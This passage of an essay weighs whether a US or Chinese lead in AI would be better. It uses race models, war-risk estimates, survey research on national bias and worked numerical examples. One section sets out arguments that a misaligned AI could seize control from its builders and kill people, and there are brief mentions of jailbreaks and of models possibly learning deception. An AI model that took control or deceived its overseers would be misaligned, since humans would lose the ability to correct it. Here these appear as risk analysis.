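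If people do carry out their threats, the damage depends on how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources goes into carrying out the worst threats. If a unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness, the future loses 2 per cent of its possible value. If it cancels 100, the future as a whole is worse than nothing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they have not looked closely at threats. Others have published little about them either, because just learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a legal system could easily ban threats. A leader who could prevent them without crushing everyone else might therefore be much better than one who couldn't, even if both had the same values. A dictator with no rivals would have nobody to fear, which is one of the few ways a world with one ruler might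 be safer than a world with many.

### If the AI takes over

The bleakest argument is that misaligned AI will take control from whoever builds it. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* summarises the reasoning in order to attack it. A trained AI could want almost anything, and most of the goals it could have would lead it to kill us. Joyful states of mind are rare among possible states, so the AI probably wouldn't have them. If this is right, it makes no difference whether an American or a Chinese company trained the AI.

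Hanson objects that this reasoning proves far too much, because it would apply to any descendants who differ from us, including human ones. This objection is stronger against the claim about joy than against the claim about killing. Human children inherit brains much like their parents' and usually grow up with people who love them. AI has no such inheritance, although it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. The objection also does little to reassure anyone who already worries about what distant human descendants will be like.

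American and Chinese developers train their models in broadly similar ways, and none of them can guarantee how the models will behave. This supports the claim that they all risk an AI takeover, but not that the risk is equally large for each of them. If the chance of a takeover were 20 per cent with a careful company in the lead and 30 per cent with a careless one, choosing the careful one would lower the chance by 10 percentage points, even though neither company's values would matter after a takeover.

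If the risk of AI takeover is the same whoever leads, it reduces the expected benefit of having the better leader. A 90 per cent chance of takeover leaves only a tenth of that benefit. But it also reduces the expected harm of a war over who leads, because the war would destroy a future that would probably have been lost anyway. The benefit and the harm shrink together, so whichever was larger may still be larger.

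### A target that everyone might miss

Who leads could also matter little because every likely leader would fall far short of what is possible. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares reaching an excellent future to sailing to an uninhabited island. Almost any crew will find a large island nearby, but a crew will miss a small, distant one unless it navigates very well. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the island is small. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, the one we would get if things went exceptionally well.

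*The case for trying to make good futures better* (2026) uses history to argue that a society is unlikely to be as good as possible if nobody designs it to be. For most of history people owned slaves, and today they torture enormous numbers of animals on farms. A future without war, poverty or disease could still waste most of its potential through one mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or leaving nearly all the stars unused.

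That future might still be wonderful for the people in it. In reply to readers' questions in 2026, Moorhouse stressed that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value could be wildly better than today's world. One reader doubted that it made sense to aim for a distant ideal instead of steadily improving the society we have. Moorhouse hoped that both approaches would mostly lead to the same actions, such as avoiding concentrated power.

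Will MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade led him to raise that estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and after closer study he lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. He adds the large caveat that these estimates leave out *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

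If a future led by China would achieve 5 per cent of the best feasible value and one led by the US 7 per cent, the difference, *d*, is only 2 per cent of that value, and somebody who wants a near-best future might reasonably work on something else. But whether the sign is positive depends on how *d* compares with *v*, the value that a catastrophe would destroy. Here *v* is only about 6 per cent, so *d/v* is a third. If moral convergence had raised the two futures to 90 and 92 per cent, *d* would be the same, but *d/v* would be about 2 per cent. So if near-best futures are a narrow target, the choice of leader matters little compared with the best future, but it may still matter compared with the risk of war.

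### Should you want your own side to win?

A narrow target might seem to justify seeking power for yourself or your country. If nobody else will ever share your values, the future will be good by your standards only if people like you control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three possibilities:

- Hardly any beings with different preferences would converge, even in good conditions.
- Humans would converge with one another, but not with AI or aliens.
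- Many humans, AI systems and aliens would converge.

People often believe the middle possibility, or a version of it in which only their fellow citizens converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this less plausible than the other two. If the target is tiny, shared human tastes are too vague to lead everyone there. People would need some other reason to converge on it, such as much better arguments for the correct view, and good arguments should persuade foreigners too. If reflection would lead Americans to agree with each other, it would probably lead Chinese people to the same view.

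MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that people should mostly act as if broad convergence were possible, because they can achieve more if it is. Suppose a person has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. If nobody converges, this raises the future to only about a millionth of the value it would have if that person controlled everything. If many would converge, the same person could do about as much good by raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000, and they think a life's work could raise it by more. They admit that the calculation doesn't hold for people who are already extremely powerful.

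### What similar outcomes would do to the sign

If every leader would produce much the same future, *d* moves towards zero but doesn't become negative. Helping the United States would then achieve very little, rather than make the long-run future worse by giving power to the wrong people. Whether the overall effect was good or bad would depend on whether the attempt made a catastrophe more or less likely.

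Suppose, with invented numbers, that chip controls make an American lead 5 percentage points more likely, that a lead has a 20 per cent chance of becoming lasting control, and that there is an 80 per cent chance the US is still a democracy when that happens. If *d*/*v* is 0.3, the controls do more good than harm as long as they add less than about 1 in 400 to the risk of catastrophe. If convergence reduces *d*/*v* to 0.03, the limit falls to about 1 in 4,000. If *d* is zero, any added risk makes the controls harmful on balance.

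Nobody should be certain enough of convergence to set *d* to zero. Someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that all leaders would reach the same destination, and puts d/v at 0.3 if they would not, should use about 0.09, which makes the limit roughly 1 in 1,400. Lowering the limit again for each of the other arguments, as if they were independent, would be a mistake, because rulers have little room to act on their moral discoveries if competition decides everything, and there are no human rulers if AI has taken over.

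## What trying to shift the lead does to safety and the risk of war

Even if the United States would use a lead in AI better than China would, and that difference would last, chip controls could still do harm, because the struggle to get ahead might cause a worse disaster than the wrong leader would. In the formula, *r* is the extra risk of catastrophe from trying to shift the lead. Most of that risk comes from the chance that developers in a hurry lose control of their AI or that a country falling behind starts a war.

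### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the danger from haste. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, and a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so taking precautions lowers it. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

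A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams choose the same level of safety, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

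s = μ/(en).

With two bitter enemies and μ = 1, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five enemies, it is 80 per cent.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between the top two, Δ, and on the enmity between them, e. Suppose the leader's safety, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, is s. To overtake the leader, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e). It therefore won't compete if the leader's safety is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. A leader who is 0.3 ahead runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster if the enmity is 1, and a 40 per cent risk if it is 0.5.

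The table gives the average chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. A higher μ, which means that skill matters more, also makes the race safer because teams gain less from skimping on precautions.

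If the leader's safety equals Δ/e, the lead divided by enmity, then chip controls make the race safer only if they widen the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. If they widen the lead from 0.30 to 0.35 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the leader's safety falls slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58.

Helping a favoured company overtake its rival can also backfire. Suppose the rival is 0.2 ahead and a donor's help moves the favoured company forward by 0.3. The favoured company now leads by only 0.1, so with an enmity of 1 the leader's safety has halved. To make up for that, the favoured company would have to be much more careful by nature than its rival, but in the model no team is naturally more careful than another.

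### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues admit that real teams would be unsure of one another's capabilities, would dislike some rivals more than others, and would keep adjusting their choices. The model also leaves out spying, sabotage, war and regulation. Once the AI works, the winner's character matters only to the other teams in the model, although it is the main reason people want to shift the lead. The percentages illustrate how a race can become dangerous and are not forecasts.

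*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI development over time. Three companies divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on stronger AI. Each month of safety work makes every later AI system safer. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4 per cent.

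Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a forecasting group's scenario, so they shouldn't be read as estimates. The comparison between one company slowing down and all of them doing so is more useful. A single company that slows to the common pace achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

Six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

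### What people do when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a racing game. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning.

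The researchers predicted that people would play more safely if the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent instead of 60 per cent, but people didn't. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 players, and found that people chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. The finding about opponents is firmer, because the effect of being ahead or behind was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

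A laggard may become discouraged rather than reckless. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) mentions that economists who model patent races have studied this effect in firms that are far behind. It would make close races the most dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. When the gap is wider, under some conditions the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

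I would expect discouragement to work better on companies than on governments.

Unlike a company, which can give up and sell something else, a government that fears for its survival has to keep competing, and it can also sabotage or attack its rival.

### Slowing a rival, speeding up, or locking the doors

Suppose an American company would build a dangerously powerful AI in 24 months and a Chinese one in 31. A crash programme brings the American date forward by six months, and the Chinese date by three because Chinese developers copy some of the discoveries. The American lead grows from 7 months to 10, but everyone has only 18 months to learn how to control such an AI. Chip controls that delayed the Chinese company by three months would produce the same 10-month lead and leave the full 24 months. Slowing a rival therefore looks better for safety than speeding up.

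Controls have slowed China somewhat. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that they make it harder for Chinese developers to get computing power on a large scale. But they also pushed the Chinese government into a much bigger effort to make its own chips. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese firms had nearly 41 per cent. Chan expects the controls to slow China in the near term and perhaps speed up its chip industry after that. If so, *q* could be positive for someone who thinks the next three years are decisive, and negative for someone who thinks the late 2030s are.

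The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, doubts that selling China more chips would make it less determined to make its own. He argues that China has always used foreign technology while learning to make its own, and would do both again. He cites 2025 projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the US would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, about 10 times as much with smuggling, and only about twice as much with large legal sales. Alexander and Chan could both be right, since controls can speed up an effort China would have made anyway.

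Controls have other drawbacks. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* lists China's retaliatory limits on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, and American blacklists that make it harder for Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences. It also argues that the controls have blocked progress towards worldwide safety rules, which would mean little without China. That is plausible, although the two governments had plenty of other reasons to distrust each other.

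Better security against theft has fewer side effects. It widens the lead without making anyone's research faster, and a leader that wants to pause needs it, because a pause achieves little if a rival can steal the model in the meantime. But according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a lead gives time to respond because a follower must first catch up, and a follower that depends little on ideas spreading from the leader catches up faster. Better security would do little to stop such a follower. Very strict security can also deter talented researchers and concentrate a whole project in a few places, where it is an easier target.

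### Would a leader use the time?

Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave time for a lot of safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the same argument in 2024, writing that the US could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this works only if the American government cares about safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

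A bigger problem is that American companies also compete with each other. A 12-month lead over China doesn't give any American company a 12-month lead over the next American company. All three companies in Gan's model could be American, and they would still race. Anthropic has shown that a company will sometimes give up six weeks on its own, but the country can use most of its lead only if the government makes every developer slow down together.

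Opponents of such rules say they would let China win the AI race. Alexander estimated how much the rules would reduce the American lead. The main American safety bills he considered would make the largest developers publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities, report the results and protect whistleblowers. He put the cost of testing at about $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train a future flagship model. People at AI companies told him that delays and paperwork would bring the total nearer to 1 per cent of training costs, and he allowed another 1 per cent for later rules. If America had 10 times China's computing power, the combined 2 per cent would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

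Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2 per cent cost shortens the lead by three to six days.

He thinks the effect is so small that it is unclear whether it is positive or negative, because safety rules could also help the US. They make companies protect their models from hackers, including Chinese spies. Location trackers on chips would make smuggling harder. American rules might strengthen officials in Beijing who want China to have its own rules, and avoiding a small disaster now could prevent a panicked overreaction later.

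This argument is convincing for the modest rules he had in mind, but it has little bearing on a long pause. He also considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules might accumulate. Ten increases of 10 per cent would multiply costs by about 2.6 and, on his scale, use up five to ten months of the lead.

Some of those rules are now law, though none of the laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

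### Which government would slow down?

There is a case that China would be more careful with advanced AI than the United States, although people who want an American lead usually assume the opposite. The Chinese Communist Party's first aim is to stay in power, so it has an obvious reason to fear an AI that could take power from it, much as it would fear an invasion. If misaligned AI is the greatest danger, the party's obsession with control might be useful, even though it is frightening in most other ways.

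Two decisions by the Chinese government suggest that it will accept slower AI progress for the sake of other goals. It turned down Nvidia's H200 chips when the US allowed their sale, even though Chinese developers were behind and short of computing power. It has also publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers replaced them with AI. A company that can't dismiss those workers saves less money by buying AI, so AI developers earn less.

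Neither decision shows that Beijing fears misaligned AI. Refusing the chips fits its campaign to make its own chips, which could help it win a longer race. The court rulings fit an ordinary fear of unemployment and unrest. Chan says Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI and mainly want to spread useful AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. How they behave now, while they are behind and have that aim, is weak evidence of what they would do if they were ahead and believed superintelligence was close.

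The party would also have to find out about the danger in time. It could place officials in every AI company to watch for it. But an official who reported a problem might get a reputation as a troublemaker, so ignoring the problem or fixing it superficially would be safer for the official. Chinese engineers couldn't easily go to the press instead.

The evidence about safety work is mixed too. American companies publish more safety research than Chinese ones, and Chan reports that Chinese models are worse at resisting *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. There is little sign so far that training models to censor themselves teaches them to deceive, though some people worry that it does. China presented a network of AI safety organisations at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Roussel and colleagues cite US polls in which 64 per cent of people said nobody should develop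 superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, so the American public may be more willing to slow down than its government.

China's government could probably order a halt to AI development more easily than the American government could, but American developers are more likely to notice that a halt is needed. A Chinese lead would have to be much safer than an American one to make up for the worse future it would bring if humans stayed in control. Suppose a future controlled by Americans is worth 100, one controlled by China's rulers is worth 80, and an AI takeover is worth nothing. If the risk of takeover is 30 per cent under an American lead, a Chinese lead is better only if it brings the risk below 12.5 per cent.

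### War

Nuclear-armed countries avoid attacking each other because the victim could strike back. AI might change that if it could find every submarine or shoot down every missile. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that China would then have reason to see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival. China might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war small. They cite a war game in which the players who were behind in AI regularly used force.

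They think the US could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. The first is that China doesn't understand what is at stake, but then the US would have little reason to race. The second is that the US hides its progress, but the huge data centres it would need are hard to hide. The third is that China expects to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country would have time for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma, because letting China steal the models would shrink the American lead, while preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

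Rendall and colleagues also fear war but give several reasons to doubt that China would strike first. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. Some experts expect countermeasures to keep nuclear deterrence working. On the other hand, the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and politicians would take AI more seriously if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. But it could make war less likely by giving leaders better information or helping them monitor agreements.

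Taiwan is the most likely place for an attempt to shift the lead to start a war, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. According to the Cairo Review's essay, Beijing might move against the island if it believed that American companies were close to AGI on Taiwanese chips. Export controls also remove a reason not to attack, since a China that could buy those chips would lose them by attacking. But with fewer chips and weaker AI, China might be less confident of winning. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

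Using the invented numbers from earlier, chip controls do more good than harm if they add less than about 1 in 400 to the risk of catastrophe. If they make a war between the US and China one percentage point more likely, and one such war in 20 would end civilisation for good, they add 1 in 2,000, which is well below that limit. But if the haste they cause makes an AI takeover half a percentage point more likely, that adds 1 in 200, which is above it. Haste may well be a larger danger to the far future than war. But a war that civilisation survived could still kill hundreds of millions of people, which is reason enough to avoid it, whatever its effect on the far future.

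### The case against racing

Max Tegmark, who rejects the plan for a coalition of democracies to race ahead, has called the contest a suicide race. In an arms race the winner is better off than the loser, but if nobody can control the AI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it.

Katzke and Futerman try not to rely on any particular estimate of that risk. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. An AI that powerful would also be the most dangerous to lose control of, and a small group that commanded it could overthrow American democracy. The advantage would probably be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave the least time to make it safe. The assumption therefore makes both *a* and *r* large in the formula. Anyone who doubts it can worry less about war, but also has less reason to race.

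Their most important claim is that the US and China face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does too. Many people think the two countries instead face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes this view, arguing that governments care more about being ahead of their rivals than about being safe.

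Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. If racing alone yields 6, a country should hold back when it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the other will too. If racing alone yields 9.8, that threshold rises to about 83 per cent. If it yields 12, the country should race however likely the other is to hold back.

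The outcome therefore depends more on how much each government thinks it would gain by winning alone than on how much it would actually gain. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he would put the gain above 6. Amadori and colleagues note that supporters of a democratic lead rarely predict with confidence that the democracies will win, but see racing as the way to improve the democracies' chances.

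Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to beat the US to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race will persuade it to start racing. They admit that an agreement would be hard to keep in the long run, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. But neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI, so each has a selfish reason to share its safety research. The US similarly told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

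## National loyalty and self-interest in judging who should lead

Many American effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, hope the United States will build AGI before China does. Someone once asked them whether evidence supports this hope or the hope is only patriotism, and invited them to imagine defending it to an open-minded person in China.

That person might say that they grew up in a village without electricity and now write software, and that over 30 years China's government has improved its citizens' lives far more than America's has. They could add that a party that still aims for communism might look after people who lose their jobs to AI, and that American law gives companies rights that AI-run companies could use to gain political influence. They could also argue that the United States expanded by destroying peoples who had weaker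 technology, which is similar to what people now fear AI will do to humanity.

Some of these points are better than others. Chinese companies can also own property, sign contracts and go to court. China's growth has been extraordinary, but it started from poverty that the same party had made worse, and Taiwan and South Korea also grew very fast. Still, the point about living standards is serious, and an American who has never had to answer it has probably heard mostly one side.

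### Judging your own side kindly

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp found that American students judged similar or identical actions differently depending on whether the US or the Soviet Union had carried them out. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) repeated the test with American and French-Canadian students. Both groups had a double standard, but the Americans' was stronger. Education and party affiliation generally made no significant difference.

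People also explain their own side's aggression more kindly than their opponents'. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the two parties engages in conflict. People asked about their own party rated love of its own members above hatred of the other party (4.47 and 3.63 on average), while people asked about the opposing party rated hatred above love (4.56 and 3.53). Israelis likewise attributed Israeli violence mainly to love of their own people and Palestinian violence mainly to hatred. Palestinians thought Israelis act mainly out of hatred, but rated love and hatred almost equally (3.34 and 3.29) when explaining their own side.

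Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same pattern in two more samples of about 640 Americans each. People who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives, but they did not think better of their own party's. Perceived threat accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how people saw their opponents. If countries are like parties in this respect, an American who fears China will tend to see Chinese spending on chips as preparation for conquest and American spending as self-defence. But these are correlations, and some people may feel threatened because they have judged the other side's motives correctly.

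In a national survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans rated an imaginary Chinese person in China lower on several social and psychological traits than an otherwise identical Japanese person in Japan.

There is less evidence about bias among Chinese people, and American results may not carry over to them. *National narcissism* is excessive pride in one's own country. *Their own worst enemy?* summarises research finding that people in the US with more of it are more likely to believe that foreign governments are conspiring, but no more likely to believe that their own is. *‘Sweet poison’ and ‘mild medicine’* found that the link between national narcissism and suspicion of one's own group differed between Chinese and American samples.

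### Knowing more about your own country

A team led by Franklin Zaromb asked 6,185 students, from one university in each of 35 countries, what share of world history their country had contributed. *We Made History* reports that the national averages added up to 1,156 per cent. Russians claimed 61 per cent, the British 55 per cent and the Swiss 11 per cent. Americans claimed 30 per cent, which put them in the lower half, as Singal (2018) notes in *"National narcissism" is rife, finds survey of 35 countries*.

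*National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* criticises the question for being vague and offering no "don't know" option. People are also bad at thinking in percentages, and nobody knows the right figure for any country. Even so, contributions can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so either most of the students greatly overestimated their own country's contribution or they didn't take the question literally.

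Singal reports that pride accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the students' answers. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes research in which people overrated the territories they knew most about, even when those territories were fictitious. So the students' answers may mainly reflect that they knew more of their own country's history than of any other's. Someone comparing the US with China can likewise overrate the country they know better without being patriotic.

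What people know also depends on what their politicians and media tell them. For *Understanding the war in Ukraine*, Beattie and Sherstoboeva (2025) surveyed at least 1,000 people in each of Russia and the US in mid-2022. They gave them a list of 20 statements about the background to the war. Ten fitted the story that dominated American media and ten fitted the Russian one, and half of each set were true.

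| Statements | Judged by | True ones accepted | False ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the American story | Americans | 65% | 65% |
| Fitting the American story | Russians | 63% | 48% |
| Fitting the Russian story | Russians | 81% | 73% |
| Fitting the Russian story | Americans | 62% | 46% |

Americans accepted false statements that suited their side exactly as often as true ones, so on average they couldn't tell them apart. Each group outperformed the other on the other country's story. Russians were more biased overall and more confident. The result depends on which 20 statements the researchers chose, and they admit that people with other political views might have chosen differently.

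### What the rest of the world thinks

People outside the US and China may seem better placed to judge who should lead. In 2025, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that people in 25 countries were more likely to trust their own country or the European Union to regulate AI than to trust the US or China. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the US and 27 per cent China, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*.

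The US did worse in 2026. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June, and people in countries including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China most to regulate AI, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The list of countries had changed, so the two surveys don't measure a trend exactly. But general opinion also shifted toward China. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, also found more confidence in Xi than in Trump. For years before that, the world had mostly preferred the US, according to ABC News' *China and Xi are seen more favorably than the US and Trump* (2026).

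Other polls are less favorable to China. The polling company Public First surveyed 18,000 people in 15 countries and found that most thought China was ahead in AI capability, but that China still trailed the US on trust (Constantin 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry 2026) describes falling confidence in both countries.

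Opinion that can flip this quickly is probably mostly about current leaders and policies, because neither country's system of government changed so fast. Such opinion is more useful to someone who expects lock-in two years from now than to someone who expects it in 40. Pew also asked who would regulate AI well, not who should be first to build the most powerful systems. People in third countries aren't neutral either. Pakistan is one of China's closest partners, and IT-Online notes that Europeans who support right-wing populist parties trust the US more on AI than other Europeans do.

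Americans care less about leading in AI than their politicians' speeches suggest. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it mattered little or not at all. Three times as many respondents thought China was ahead as thought the US was. In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if the US might lose its lead as a result (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz, 2026).

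### Who profits from the race

A person with no national loyalty might still want Americans to believe in a race with China, because that belief is worth a lot of money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted it. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that his account was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

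Defence contractors made similar arguments. Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI to counter China, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. In January 2025 Scale's chief executive bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that America must win the AI war.

Companies also use China as an argument against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and cited the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they say would help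 China.

Some of these people surely believe what they say, as Transformer acknowledges. But a listener should be suspicious of how well each company's idea of beating China fits its business. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter chip controls. Nvidia, which would like to sell those developers chips, calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. They can't both be right about how to win, so at least one of them is giving bad advice that would help its own sales.

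Transformer has interests of its own. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation also funded two research organisations that, by Transformer's account, helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on chip controls. The article is more credible because Transformer discloses all this and criticises a story that its funder's money helped spread.

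The Chinese government and Chinese companies benefit from the opposite story, in which China only wants to spread useful AI through its economy and nobody needs to race. If foreigners believe that, export controls are harder to justify and Chinese models are easier to sell. These interests are harder to trace than American ones because China has nothing like America's public records of political donations. The head of the American Edge Project has accused China of a coordinated campaign to turn Americans against data centres, but Meta funds that group, so the accusation also comes from an interested party.

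Some evidence for the Chinese story doesn't depend on trusting anyone's motives. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and the government hasn't made a concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power in one project. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan includes exploring paths to it. Budgets are better evidence here than speeches or plans, though China's spending could grow quickly if its leaders changed their minds.

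### What a biased opinion is worth

Suppose Americans say the US should lead 90 per cent of the time when an American lead would be better, and 70 per cent of the time when it wouldn't. You think the two cases are equally likely, and then an American tells you the US should lead. Out of 100 cases of each kind, you would hear this 90 times when it was true and 70 times when it was false, so the chance that it is true is 90 in 160, or about 56 per cent. If you heard it from a judge who said it 90 per cent of the time when it was true and only 10 per cent when it was false, the chance would be 90 per cent.

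An American's preference for China is much more informative. On the same assumptions, you would hear it 10 times when an American lead was better and 30 times when it wasn't, so the chance that an American lead is better falls to one in four.

When ten Americans all say "our side", the tenth opinion adds very little to the first, because they went to similar schools and follow much of the same news. If they had reached their opinions independently, the chance that they were right would rise above 92 per cent.

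However, bias doesn't make Americans' claim that their side should lead evidence against an American lead. It would be evidence against one only if Americans made the claim more often when it was false. That is unlikely in a free country, but it can happen with praise for a dictatorship, since the worst governments may punish criticism most severely.

Bias also does not cancel a person's other evidence. Suppose an American starts at even odds and thinks that the arguments about courts and elections favour the US by 2 to 1. She also treats her strong feeling as 3 to 1 evidence, which makes her about 86 per cent sure. If she learns that her feeling is worth only 9 to 7, as in the example, her confidence should fall to 72 per cent, a large correction that should still leave her favouring the US.

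Loyalty also affects which arguments people look for and how hard they test them, so her 2 to 1 may be too high as well. But other people, including people in China, can check an argument about courts but not a feeling.

A claim can also be both self-serving and correct. Newser describes research in which people from eight Allied countries estimated their own country's share of the Allied effort in the Second World War, and the national estimates added up to about 300 per cent. When the researchers asked them to consider all eight powers, most lowered their estimates considerably. Russians still claimed 64 per cent, and the psychologist Henry Roediger thinks they may be right, at least about the war in Europe. The Soviet Union lost an estimated 14 per cent of its population in the war.

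Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to respond in a certain way, not an error. If both sides in a conflict think they act out of love and their enemies out of hatred, they can't both be entirely right, but one may be much closer to the truth. Similarly, Americans and Chinese people both favour their own governments, but that doesn't make the governments equally good.

### Distrusting your own country

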